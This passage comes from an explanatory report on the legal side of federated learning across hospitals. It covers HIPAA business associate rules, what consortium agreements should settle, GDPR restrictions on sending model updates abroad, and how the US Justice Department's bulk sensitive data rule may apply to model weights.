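This account is useful but provides little evidence of how approval works for real patient records. At that stage the members had trained only on a public collection of medical text, so they had not tested whether five national systems would approve the same project at the same time. All five countries also apply the GDPR, so the network did not have to address transfers outside Europe.

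### Business associates in the United States

HIPAA has no equivalent of joint controllers. If the three hospitals were American, each would be responsible for its own PHI. The company would be a *business associate* if it received PHI to do regulated work for them, such as improving the quality of care. It would then need a contract with each hospital and would have direct duties under HIPAA. If the updates are not PHI, receiving them does not make the company a business associate.

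According to HHS, a researcher does not become a business associate just by doing research for a hospital. A university that receives PHI for research needs another legal basis, usually patients' authorisations or a waiver. The same server operator might therefore need a business associate contract for a quality project but not for a research project.

HHS treats a cloud provider that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate even if the provider has no decryption key. An aggregator that receives encrypted updates should expect the same treatment, unless an expert has determined that the updates are de-identified as the aggregator holds them.

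HIPAA lets a business associate combine several hospitals' PHI, which it calls *data aggregation*, if every hospital's contract allows it. The company could use this provision to average updates for a model that helps all three hospitals reduce readmissions, but not to build a product for its own customers.

When HHS issued the rule in 2000, it gave an example of data aggregation in which a hospital association combines its members' data to compare their performance. HHS said the association could not disclose one hospital's PHI to another unless some other rule allowed it. So if hospital A could extract hospital B's patient data from the averaged model, the data aggregation provision alone would not permit the company to send hospital A the model.

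### What the agreements must settle

Agreements also have to control what happens inside each hospital. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) argue that training is unauthorised processing if it takes place outside the approved institution, after the approval expires or for an unapproved purpose, even when the records stay where they are. In their example, a hospital's ethics approval expires during a study, but its computer keeps training the model and nobody notices.

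This is right about purpose, because the GDPR limits what a hospital may do with its own records. Whether it is right about expiry depends more on national law. Ethics approval is separate from the legal basis for processing, so continuing after approval lapses breaches data protection law only if the processing depended on that approval, for example because a national research statute required it.

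Zhang and colleagues built software that checks before every round whether a hospital has permission to train. The study must still be approved, the hospital's membership must still be valid, and its role must include training. If any of this information is missing, the software blocks training. It gave the expected result for all 47 test requests, 19 of which tested its security, including attempts to get around the rules. They also installed it at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia.

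The software can enforce an expiry date much more reliably than a contract can. But a request lists only the hospital, the study, the time and whether the job is training or evaluation, not which variables the code reads. The software could therefore approve a job that uses far more of the record than the protocol allows. Chomutare and colleagues say that for every job, each site needs someone who thoroughly understands the code.

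Pirmani, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Design of FLKit*, present an online guide for people starting federated health projects. It recommends settling liabilities, decisions about the model's design, audit records, access, and how partners will share and eventually retire the model. For the three hospitals, the agreements should cover at least:

- *Code.* Name the person at each hospital who approves every version, and require a new approval if anyone changes the model's structure or inputs.
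- *Purpose and expiry.* List the approved uses and variables, and stop each hospital's training automatically on the day its approval ends.
- *Individual updates.* State who can open a single hospital's update and when the company must delete it.
- *Attack testing.* Decide who runs the tests, on which patients, and what result stops the project. A clause that bans re-identification should make an exception for these tests.
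- *Breaches.* Require the company to report quickly. Under the GDPR a hospital normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after learning of a breach, while HIPAA gives a business associate up to 60 days to tell the hospital.
- *Patients' requests.* Give patients one contact point, and say who must act when a request affects the shared model.
- *Departure.* Say whether a hospital that leaves can keep the model, what happens to its old updates, and whether the others may continue.

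If hospital C leaves, hospitals A and B can each work out the other's update from the average. The agreement should therefore set a minimum number of hospitals and require training to stop if the project falls below it. The same rule should apply when a hospital's approval expires, since the software would then exclude that hospital and might leave only two.

### One update crosses the Atlantic

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. This restriction would apply if a German hospital in the project sent an update that counts as personal data to an aggregator in the United States.

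If the update is personal data, sending it abroad is a data transfer. The hospital needs a legal basis for sharing the update and a separate ground for the transfer. It must also tell patients about the transfer.

The simplest ground may be the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission accepts that American companies provide adequate protection if they certify that they follow certain rules. Many universities and other nonprofits can't join, because the US regulators that enforce the framework have no authority over them. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so the hospital should check that the framework is still valid before relying on it.

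The main alternative is *standard contractual clauses*, which the Commission has written for exporters and recipients to sign. The hospital must also assess whether American law, including surveillance law, would undermine those clauses. If it would, the hospital needs extra protection. The EDPB, in its guidance on transfers, accepts some designs in which the recipient cannot read the data, such as encryption with keys kept in Europe. This favours encrypted updates over ordinary averaging, in which the company reads each update. German rules on cloud computing in health care may be stricter, so the clauses may not be enough.

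If the update is anonymous, the transfer rules do not apply, so the hospital can send it abroad without certification or contractual clauses. The hospital should keep the evidence of anonymity in case a regulator asks for it.

Whether sending updates abroad counts as a data transfer may depend on the aggregator's role. Under the EDPB's draft, an American company acting as a processor can't rely on its own inability to identify patients, but an independent American university might be able to.

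Even then, it is unclear whether the transfer rules apply to data that are personal for the sender but anonymous for the recipient. The EDPB wrote, in discussing *SRB*, that sharing such data was a transfer of personal data "regardless of the receiving entity's perspective". But that case concerned the duty to inform people, not transfers abroad. The university could argue that the transfer rules protect people from what happens to their data abroad, and that people face little risk if nobody there can identify them.

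The university would have to consider whether others besides its own staff could identify people from an update. The EDPB's draft lists foreign intelligence agencies among those whose ability to do so may matter, and notes that they may have a lot of computing power and fewer legal limits. Until a court settles the question, the hospital would be safer treating a doubtful update as personal data and signing the clauses.

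The project could avoid much of this by putting the aggregator in Europe. It would still have to assess the averaged model before sending it to any American hospital that took part. There may also be a transfer if an American engineer logs in to a German server and can see personal data. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani do not rule out that access through a federated network counts as a transfer.

### The American rule on bulk data

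A US Justice Department rule restricts transfers of Americans' data to certain countries for national security reasons. According to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* (2025), the rule took effect in April 2025 and the department began enforcing it on 8 July. The law-firm guide Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026) still describes its restrictions on health data as sweeping.

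The rule, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries or at least half owned by them, along with those companies' foreign employees and most people living in those countries. It does not restrict sending American patients' data to a German hospital as such, but the terms of a sale or licence to a German company must forbid the company from reselling or relicensing the data to anyone the rule covers.

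The limits apply to data about more than the following numbers of Americans in any 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Certain other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
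| Other linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest relevant threshold applies.

The US Justice Department's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), covers data even when it is anonymised, de-identified or encrypted, because the department says hostile governments may be able to re-identify it. The department refused some commenters' request to exempt data de-identified through HIPAA's Expert Determination method, so a hospital can comply with HIPAA and still break this rule.

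The rule bans selling or licensing bulk data to anyone it covers. It allows contracts with suppliers, employees and investors if the American organisation follows federal security requirements. A Chinese cloud company could therefore run an aggregator for American health data under those requirements, but not for bulk genomic data, which the rule bans from all these arrangements.

Several exemptions could help a health project. They cover:

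- work under a US federal grant or contract, as far as the grant or contract covers it;
- de-identified or pseudonymised data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug or device;
- clinical investigations regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and some safety monitoring after a product is on sale;
- transactions that federal law or certain international agreements require or authorise.

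The department interprets the grant exemption narrowly. In one of its examples, a federal grant pays only for a research institution's equipment, so the institution can't use the exemption to share genomic data with a foreign laboratory.

Unpaid research often needs no exemption. In another example, an American researcher exchanges bulk biological data with a researcher in one of the listed countries while co-writing a paper. The exchange is not a sale or licence because no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. It would be a sale or licence if a university in that country paid for the research with a grant that required the American to share data.

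Federated projects fall between these examples because each hospital gets a useful model in return for its updates. A prosecutor might argue that the model is payment. The hospitals could reply that the department considered the two researchers' exchange non-commercial even though each benefited from the other's data. That reply is weaker if a partner plans to sell the model.

### Do model weights fall under the bulk data rule?

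The rule covers health data "in any format" but excludes data, including trade secrets, that do not relate to an individual. It doesn't specify which category model weights belong to.

The department's closest example is a chatbot that was trained on bulk personal data and can reproduce Americans' health records. Licensing it to a company the rule covers is illegal if the developer knew, or should have known, that users could extract the records. The department also says that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to bulk data. This suggests that weights fall under the rule when someone can use them to recover enough people's data, not merely because the model was trained on such data.

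Suppose three American hospitals with 4,000 patients each train a model together, and a Chinese company can recover 1% of the records from it, or 120 people. If the threshold counts only recoverable records, 120 is below the 10,000 for health data but above the 100 for genomic data. If it counts everyone in the training data, all 12,000 patients count, which exceeds both thresholds. The chatbot example supports the first reading but doesn't settle the question, and a hospital could hardly be sure that no one would ever recover more than 1%.

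Who sends the updates also matters, because the thresholds apply separately to each American organisation and each foreign recipient. If each hospital dealt directly with the Chinese company, it would send updates based on only 4,000 patients, whereas an American university that collected all the updates and passed them on would send updates based on 12,000. But the hospitals can't split their contracts just to stay below a threshold, because the rule bans evasion. The Department of Justice (2025) says this ban also applies to people outside the United States.

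Encrypting the updates would not exempt them from the rule, because the rule defines access without regard to security measures. Encryption could still help the hospitals meet the security requirements for a supplier contract, as long as the supplier doesn't have the key. If the hospitals are unsure whether they may go ahead, they can apply for a licence, and the department tries to decide applications within 45 days.
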